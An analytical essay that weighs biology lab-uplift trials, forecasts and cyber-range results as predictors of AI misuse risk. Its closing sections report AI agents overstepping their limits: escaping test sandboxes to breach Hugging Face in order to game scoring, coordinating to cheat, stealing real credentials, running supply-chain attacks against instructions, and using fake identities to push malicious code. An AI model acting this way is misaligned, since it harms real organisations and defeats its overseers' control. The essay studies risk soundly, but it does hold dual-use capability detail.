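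The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The table combines results from Hong and colleagues with the rounded success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*. A ratio above one means the group with models did better.

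| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio of success rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

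The group with models did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main outcome. This can happen because the main outcome required the same person to succeed at every task in a sequence. Active Site explains the low completion rate as the product of the success rates for the separate tasks, but the tasks were not independent. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have completed the sequence. Four people with models and five without them completed it, presumably because some people were good at both tasks. With so few completions, one or two people's results could reverse the comparison.

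Cell culture gives the best evidence of a benefit. Among all participants, the difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. These results call for some caution because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the models' favour, and did not adjust for having tested several outcomes. Restricting the analysis to people who kept attending can also bias the comparison if the two groups dropped out for different reasons. I think models probably helped with cell culture, but the trial could not measure precisely how much.

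Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI models was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary says it was ahead at 16 of 17.) The 21 leads are not independent pieces of evidence, because a group in which more people begin a task will tend to stay ahead at the later steps too. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the AI models helped.

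Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second week and the eighth, those with access to language models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The trial's main result does not show that AI fails to help novices in the laboratory. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if models had no effect. Data that would be unsurprising in that case may fit a useful effect just as well.

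With five successes in the internet group, about 13 people in the other group would have had to complete the sequence for the difference to reach significance. That is a success rate of 17%, more than two and a half times that of the internet group, so the study could easily have missed a smaller real benefit. If three more people with models had succeeded, the estimate would have changed from a 21% disadvantage to a 38% advantage, and neither result would have been significant. The confidence interval runs from 0.24, which would mean that models seriously hindered people, to 2.62, which would mean that they helped a great deal.

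Hong and colleagues tried to get a more precise estimate by combining all five tasks in one Bayesian model. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the tasks that many people completed help estimate the effect on those that few completed. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the model's assumptions there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

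The pooled estimate seems a better guide to the size of the effect than the main outcome, but it has weaknesses. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished. The average of 1.42 could also hide differences between tasks, and the results for cell culture and cloning suggest there may be some. I think that models available in mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest benefit on individual tasks, that a very large benefit is unlikely, and that the effect on completing the whole sequence remains largely unknown.

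The laboratory benefit was smaller than one would expect if written test scores carried over directly. Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 on the written tests. In the laboratory, the odds ratio was about 1.8 for cell culture, where the evidence of benefit was strongest, and no higher for any of the other four tasks. The participants and tasks differed between the studies, but newer models cannot explain the gap, because both groups used models of the same generation and some participants used exactly the same ones. Researchers have since reanalyzed the transcripts to look for possible explanations.

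The trial was only a proxy for misuse. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attack would be harder in these respects. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, and could study between sessions and ask other people for help. One of the trial's organisers writes, in an account published by METR, that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world.

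### What experts and superforecasters had predicted

People have to interpret a test score to predict laboratory performance from it. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded what informed people expected before they knew the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), who each gave an expected completion rate for the three core tasks.

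| Group | Internet only (median) | With models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The median respondent expected about five times as many people with models to finish as actually did. The researchers who ran the trial were even more optimistic. When they decided how many people to recruit, they assumed that about 19% would finish without models and 40% with them.

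Forecasters overestimated how many novices could do the work at all, and most also overestimated how much models would add. Virologists overestimated the number of capable novices the most, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they expected models to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, a relative increase of a third, which is about the same as the later pooled estimate for the core sequence. Superforecasters expected the rate to double. The virologists' closer estimate could well be a coincidence, since there were only 17 of them and the medians come from two separate questions. Still, it suggests that the superforecasters were more accurate overall mainly because they expected fewer novices to succeed, not because they better estimated what models would add.

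Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the results. The survey also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six of the 65 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable after one trial with a wide confidence interval, particularly since many routes to such an outbreak do not involve novices. Respondents gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeed with models and 5% without.

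### Newer models

The most recent model in the Active Site trial came out in August 2025. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They were predicting slow progress, and their previous forecasts had been too high. Parry and colleagues point out that on benchmarks, by contrast, models have tended to improve faster than most forecasters expected.

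More recently, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a cloning protocol over several rounds of laboratory testing. This shows that a model's suggestions can be tested and refined in the laboratory, but it does not measure how well a novice could carry them out, which was the difficulty in the Active Site trial.

Developers have had to make decisions about newer models without such a trial. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons, but was less certain about people who already have expertise. In July, it treated the more capable Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons. The published laboratory evidence is about models roughly a year older, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that classification.

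New tests may not answer this question soon, because much of the attention has moved from novices to experts. In an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the company already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. The assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants. No published trial has yet measured whether models help experts in the laboratory, although the planning exercises suggest that experts may be better able than novices to use a model's output.

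## Why did the laboratory trial and the biology tests disagree?

Models greatly improved novices' answers to written questions but helped them much less with laboratory work. The trial may have had too few participants to detect a larger benefit. Or the novices may have lacked manual skills that written advice couldn't supply, received wrong advice from the models, or not known how to get good advice from them. The explanation matters because a better model could correct wrong advice within months but would do little for novices who lack manual skills.

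### How much the small sample explains

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

Low power is a weaker explanation for the cloning results. Twelve of the 77 people with models completed the cloning task, as did 14 of the 76 without. These counts give an odds ratio of 0.82, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.9, compared with an odds ratio of 4.16 on the written tests. A larger trial would have narrowed the interval, but it would probably not have found a fourfold increase in the odds of success. Something other than sample size probably kept the models from helping with cloning.

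### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biologists would have predicted the trial's result because tacit knowledge is important in laboratory work. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI makes a large difference if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but contributes less, at least for now, if the hard part is carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice. Written protocols also need adapting to the local equipment, reagents and even water, and a novice may not know what to change.

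People who doubt that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier sometimes cite Anders Breivik, who had no real training but built a large bomb for his 2011 attacks in Norway. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work alone. But it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up, and lessons from making explosives may not apply to working with living cells.

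The participants' preference for YouTube supports the tacit-knowledge explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, more easily from a demonstration than from text. If so, some of this knowledge is not very tacit, because a novice can learn it from a video, though not from a chatbot that mostly writes.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet far more novices than expected managed it with the internet alone, and it also had the best evidence that models helped. Cloning required much of the work to be done on a computer before the lab work began, but the models gave no apparent benefit. If models helped so little mainly because novices lacked hands-on skill, we would expect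 roughly the opposite pattern.

"Tacit knowledge" can also mean either manual skill or practical judgement. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal, the co-founder of the laboratory-software company Benchling, gives the example of working out why cells have died partway through a procedure. This is hard to learn from a textbook, but it is a reasoning problem, and a model could in principle learn to do it from records of real experiments. Benchling built a benchmark from thousands of such experiments to test this. A lack of practical judgement could therefore stop being a barrier as models improve, but a lack of manual skill would probably remain one for longer.

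### What the laboratory notebooks showed

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND. They and a colleague used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants did, and read the participants' conversations with the models.

Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on an early step of the cloning task. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Anyone who examined the sequences closely enough could work out the answer on a computer. The researchers chose this step because everything after it depended on it, they expected models to be good at it given enough context, and they could check the outcome in the notebooks.

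According to the trial's original coding, almost nobody failed at this step. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those were coded as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA, so most people seemed to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

But the coding counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces, even if the participant also asked for several wrong ones. So Rodriguez and colleagues looked up what each person had used in their last attempt at assembly. Twenty-seven people used a wrong combination, including the four the original coding had counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method.

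| People with models | Original coding | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and method | – | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate at the bench | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

Both columns show the same number of successes. The apparent success rate nearly doubles because the recount leaves out people whose plan could not have worked no matter how skilfully they carried it out.

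Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" 41%. This is best treated as an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable plan, and the other 31 had succeeded as often as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 people would have completed the task. If none of the 31 had succeeded even with a workable plan, the total would have stayed at 12, or 20%. The real figure probably lies between the two.

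Using the last attempt could also inflate the figure. Someone might have started with the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to other pieces. In the recount, that person would count as having failed at the computer. The figure could also be too low, because some of the 29 may have found the right plan too late to finish, and would have succeeded with more time.

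Even at 41%, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not complete the task. After the recount, poor laboratory skill can explain a smaller share of the failures, but it may well still explain a large share.

### Wrong advice or poor questions?

The counts alone do not show that the models caused the wrong choices, because participants might have ignored good advice or never given the model the sequences it needed. The conversations are more direct evidence, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models frequently gave incorrect advice in them. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for cloning, whereas participants readily got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Participants with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to get it right.

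Fourteen people completed the cloning task without any model, so they could evidently find a workable plan on the internet. The cloning result could be explained by the models' advice being, on average, no better than what people could find for themselves, even if it didn't mislead everyone.

The participants' skill in using models is harder to assess. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and 40% never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. The evidence is fairly weak, because the interval is wide and people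 who were struggling may have asked for help more often. The amount of use is also a poor measure of the quality of the questions.

The quality of novices' questions probably matters a good deal. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use the correct technical terms. A novice may leave out the detail on which the answer depends. In the written study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices using them. Scale AI, whose researchers worked on that study, concludes that a model's capability does not determine risk on its own, and that how people use models plays a significant part.

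Wrong advice and poor questions overlap as explanations, because a better model can give good advice even when the question is poor. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much less robust to low-quality prompts than 2026 models were. The 2026 models also no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that the earlier models had made in the trial, including recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of assembly. A novice whose vague question got a wrong answer in 2025 might now get the right answer to the same question. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that future trials could find greater uplift, though this remains untested.

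### Would better advice have changed the main result?

Correct advice on a single computational step might not help anyone complete the whole core sequence, which also required cell culture and virus production. Only 18% of people with models managed virus production. On the most favourable reading of the recount, good advice would have raised the number who completed cloning from 12 to about 25. Four of the original 12 also completed the other core tasks. If a third of the 25 had done the same, about eight people would have finished the sequence instead of four. That is 11% of the group, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, but a statistically significant difference would have required about 13 people. The true number would probably be lower than eight, because the additional people might be less skilled than the first 12.

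Nobody could complete the sequence without getting past this step, and about half of those who requested materials failed to do so. Correcting the models' error here would therefore let more people reach the later steps. The models may also have made similar mistakes at other steps, in which case a better model would help with those too.

Both points seem right. The reanalysis makes it doubtful that hands-on skill was the only serious barrier, but it does not show that people with a 2026 model would finish much more often. Rodriguez and colleagues chose a step they expected models to do well on, so newer models may not have improved as much at helping a novice whose cells are dying for no obvious reason.

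### Reading raw data and choosing experiments

If the only problem were novices' manual skills and the questions they asked, models working alone should do well on realistic laboratory material. Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 offer some evidence on whether they do.

In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says it built the benchmark because existing ones use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

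Edison Scientific gives agents the raw data behind published papers in computational biology and asks them to rebuild the analysis. A program then compares 138 of their outputs with those of the original studies. In October 2026 the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had an average score of 0.523. Even the best model therefore has a lot of room to improve on these tasks, although they involve no laboratory work and no novices.

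Models seem to have more trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from the older LAB-Bench, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and gave agents only the information available at the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. An expert using the same model might supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice usually could not.

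The 41% score does not mean that models are right 41% of the time in a laboratory. The criteria come from one laboratory's actual decisions, and another competent laboratory might have decided differently. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that a model passed trivially, which lowers the scores by design, and each agent attempted each task only once. Still, together with Edison Scientific's results, the score suggests that part of the gap between written tests and laboratory work exists before the hands-on work begins.

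### When no novice does the work

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had robots run the experiments instead of novices. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how they connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and had it improve a method of producing proteins without living cells. The model designed a set of mixtures, software checked that the robots could make them, and the robots ran the reactions. The model then used the measurements to design the next set. People only prepared, loaded and unloaded materials.

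The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost of producing a test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, 40% below the best previously published result, and the yield rose by 27%. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a cloning protocol 79 times as efficient in the project with Red Queen Bio.

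Participants in the Active Site trial could also use GPT-5, though only for about the last two weeks. Novices with models did no better at cloning there than novices without them. In the Red Queen Bio project, however, a model of that generation contributed to real laboratory results in cloning when someone else did the physical work and returned clean data.

These projects were easier than the trial because the model was improving a process that already worked and could use measurements to check whether each change had helped. Ginkgo's robots also allowed it to fail thousands of times. A novice in the trial had to get several unfamiliar procedures to work at all. The 40% figure also compares GPT-5's result with an earlier published one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from being able to run 36,000 reactions. The gap does seem to shrink when machines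 or trained staff carry out the work, but that evidence is about organisations with well-equipped laboratories, and we can infer little from it about a person working alone.

### How quickly the trial's findings go out of date

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and warned against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that had hindered participants. The finding that models gave poor advice on choosing DNA was therefore out of date within about 15 months of the trial's end.

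Other parts of the result should last longer. A new model does not improve a beginner's manual skill, so the finding that few novices could produce a virus in eight weeks with the internet alone is probably still a reasonable guide. How well people use models will change faster than manual skill but more slowly than the models themselves, as people gain experience and models get better at handling vague questions. Cheap laboratory robots or good live video guidance could make even the findings about manual skill outdated.

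Active Site recommends repeating such trials regularly, but each one takes months and needs a laboratory and many participants. Developers could run a much quicker check whenever they release a model, by testing it on the questions that participants asked in the last trial and seeing whether it still makes the mistakes that stopped them. If the new model doesn't make those mistakes, the old trial no longer supports a claim that it gives little help. Finding out how much help it gives would still require a new trial, because people who get the right answer at one step may get stuck at the next.

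## Do cyber evaluations predict attacks on real systems?

In biology, tests and practice differed partly because a person had to do the laboratory work. A model can carry out every step of a network attack itself, so cyber results should carry over better to real systems, and on the whole they seem to. In 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations during tests that were meant to stay inside a simulation. But nobody knows how often such attacks would succeed, and even the best simulations leave out the staff who watch for intruders.

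### What the tests include and leave out

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is given a program that was built to contain a weakness, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system without a usable flaw. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started building its own cyber ranges because these exercises were too simple, not very realistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

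Vulnerability benchmarks test whether a model can find or exploit flaws in software. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security firm Irregular, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set route to the goal, which puts the model much closer to the position of a real attacker facing an unknown target. But the target is still a product, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model could attack an organisation whose staff might notice something odd and disconnect a machine.

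In most cyber ranges, nobody responds to an attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. It can score well by rapidly trying everything, which might get it caught within minutes on a monitored network.

Ranges also tend to leave out the ordinary traffic, real users and forgotten old machines of a working network. Leaving out defenders can only make a range easier, but leaving these out could make it easier or harder than a real network. Irrelevant systems waste an attacker's time, but ordinary traffic can hide an intruder, and an old machine may be the easiest way in.

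AISI's results give some idea of how well performance on isolated tasks predicts performance on a range. AISI has 95 isolated tasks, covering skills such as web exploitation and cryptography. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were also the first two models to complete an AISI range.

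Results on isolated tasks were a poorer guide to results on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, for open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 on a range. The isolated-task result alone would have overstated the model's ability to carry out a long attack.

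The isolated tasks have also become too easy to separate the best models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing. AISI had estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, but AISI could not measure by how much because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

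### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The network has four sections and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The agent begins with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in. AISI's designers also arranged the weaknesses in a sequence that leads to the goal.

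| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

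Ten attempts per model are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance, although the newer one also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. About a month later, the newer version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, so the April failure gave little lasting reassurance about industrial systems.

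AISI judged from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with three separate groups of Windows systems, stricter controls on administrators and automated protection on its computers. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI planted no route to it.

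Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which led on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both newer models succeeded in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

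GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

With twelve successes in twelve runs, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 78%. That bound applies only to one network in one set-up, and more runs on the same network would not show how the model does on others. A reassuring result may also not hold for the next model. The model that did best on a weakly defended range could not complete the hardened one, but its successor completed it every time. AISI's specialists, who knew the range better than anyone, did not expect this.

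A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, which made the test easier. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, and much weaker evidence about whether they can get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

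Zero Energy also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation and disabled the models' safeguards. The network had no cloud services, real users or old systems, which would be unusual for a company today.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* gives his reason, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both judgements seem right, because a security team makes a real network harder to attack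 than the simulated one, while poor maintenance makes it easier. Nobody has measured what share of companies are harder or easier to attack than the simulated network.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical in cybersecurity. Results from one simulated network can do little more than support that rating, since OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to a wide range of well-defended systems.

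The disabled safeguards matter less if people can soon download a model of similar ability. Haigh expects this to happen during 2027, because open-weight models have been four to six months behind the best closed ones. Attackers could then run such a model without the developer's safeguards, much as AISI did.

### Tests on real software and a live network

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on the 226 FrontierCyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

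| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Specialists' difficulty ratings predicted the models' performance poorly. Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. A company's systems may therefore be vulnerable to a model even if they would be hard for a human to attack.

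Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile device. These flaws also exist outside the test, because the same products are in use there, but an attacker would still need to reach a vulnerable copy and avoid discovery. Astra found another flaw in a browser while Irregular had a standard protection switched off. In normal use, that flaw would not have given an attacker control of the browser. OpenAI reports that in its own tests the model did fully compromise a browser.

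The Elite results are a useful check on Zero Energy. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", and AISI called its own network "hardened", so the word evidently covers a wide range of defences. In a separate set of shorter tasks, Astra scored about the same as Sol at evading defences (52% and 51%) but higher on the other skills tested. A model that gets better at breaking in may therefore not improve as much against a company that is watching for intruders.

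Controlled comparisons with human testers on live networks are much rarer. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, behind one professional. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. Most of the professionals did better than existing agents such as Codex.

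No model had completed The Last Ones at the time, so an agent could evidently compete with professionals at finding weaknesses in a large, unfamiliar network before any model could finish a much smaller simulated attack. The two tests measured different things, since ARTEMIS did not have to turn its findings into a complete takeover. The agents also raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces, which a text-based range would not test. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise, so although it took place on a live network, it did not show how the agents would fare against defenders trying to stop them.

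### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions.

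The model's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as secret, so they had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account. The estimate of the model's share of the work is Anthropic's own.

Anthropic had some warning from its evaluations, which it said had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The level of ability measured in tests was less alarming. AISI later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the month it detected the campaign, could complete 80% of cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate used a deliberately small computing budget, which understates what the model can do, and it describes the model working alone. In the campaign, people chose the targets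 and directed the work, and a model that can do many short tasks quickly is very useful to someone who can combine them.

This is the only major case in which attackers deliberately used a released product, so it is the most direct evidence about misuse in deployment. However, the model involved is more than a year old.

### Breaches during tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents breached Hugging Face with no human attacker involved. OpenAI was testing the agents to measure its models' maximum cyber ability, in an environment that should have been isolated. The agents reached the internet and then Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face detected and contained the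 intrusion days before OpenAI learned of it.

Published cyber-range tests had shown only part of this ability. In April, AISI had shown that a model could attack a small, weakly defended network, but a technology company's production systems are harder to attack. The models' behavior had given clearer warnings. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had coordinated to cheat some weeks earlier, when they were mistakenly given impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate problems and resumed training, but the agents were coordinating again within days. AISI's list of publications also includes a March benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a test environment. People had thought of the separate dangers, but nobody seems to have combined them into a forecast of such a breach.

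OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own logs. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left another company's test environment connected to the internet. One model took credentials and data from a real company's database. Another published malicious software that a security firm downloaded and ran.

The models' instructions said that they had no internet access and were working in a simulation. An article in The Conversation, where academics write about current affairs, summarises what Anthropic found in the models' written reasoning. One model correctly concluded that it had reached a real system, then went back to treating it as a simulation. A second recognised that the target was real but continued, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. The third and most advanced model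 stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These beliefs matter a great deal for predicting what a model would do in deployment, where it would usually have better reason to think its targets were real. They matter less for capability, because the attack worked whatever the model believed. How well evaluations predicted that success depends on the three organisations' defences. AISI's conclusion from The Last Ones already applied to weakly defended targets, but if these organisations were well defended, the early ranges understated what the models could do.

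Another case came to light in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics. The agent opened public and non-public files.

### The 122 runs with internet access

AISI also had an incident in late July, described in its *Incident Report*. It had run seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people.

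Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though a few actions had limited effects, and said that several attempts came close to succeeding.

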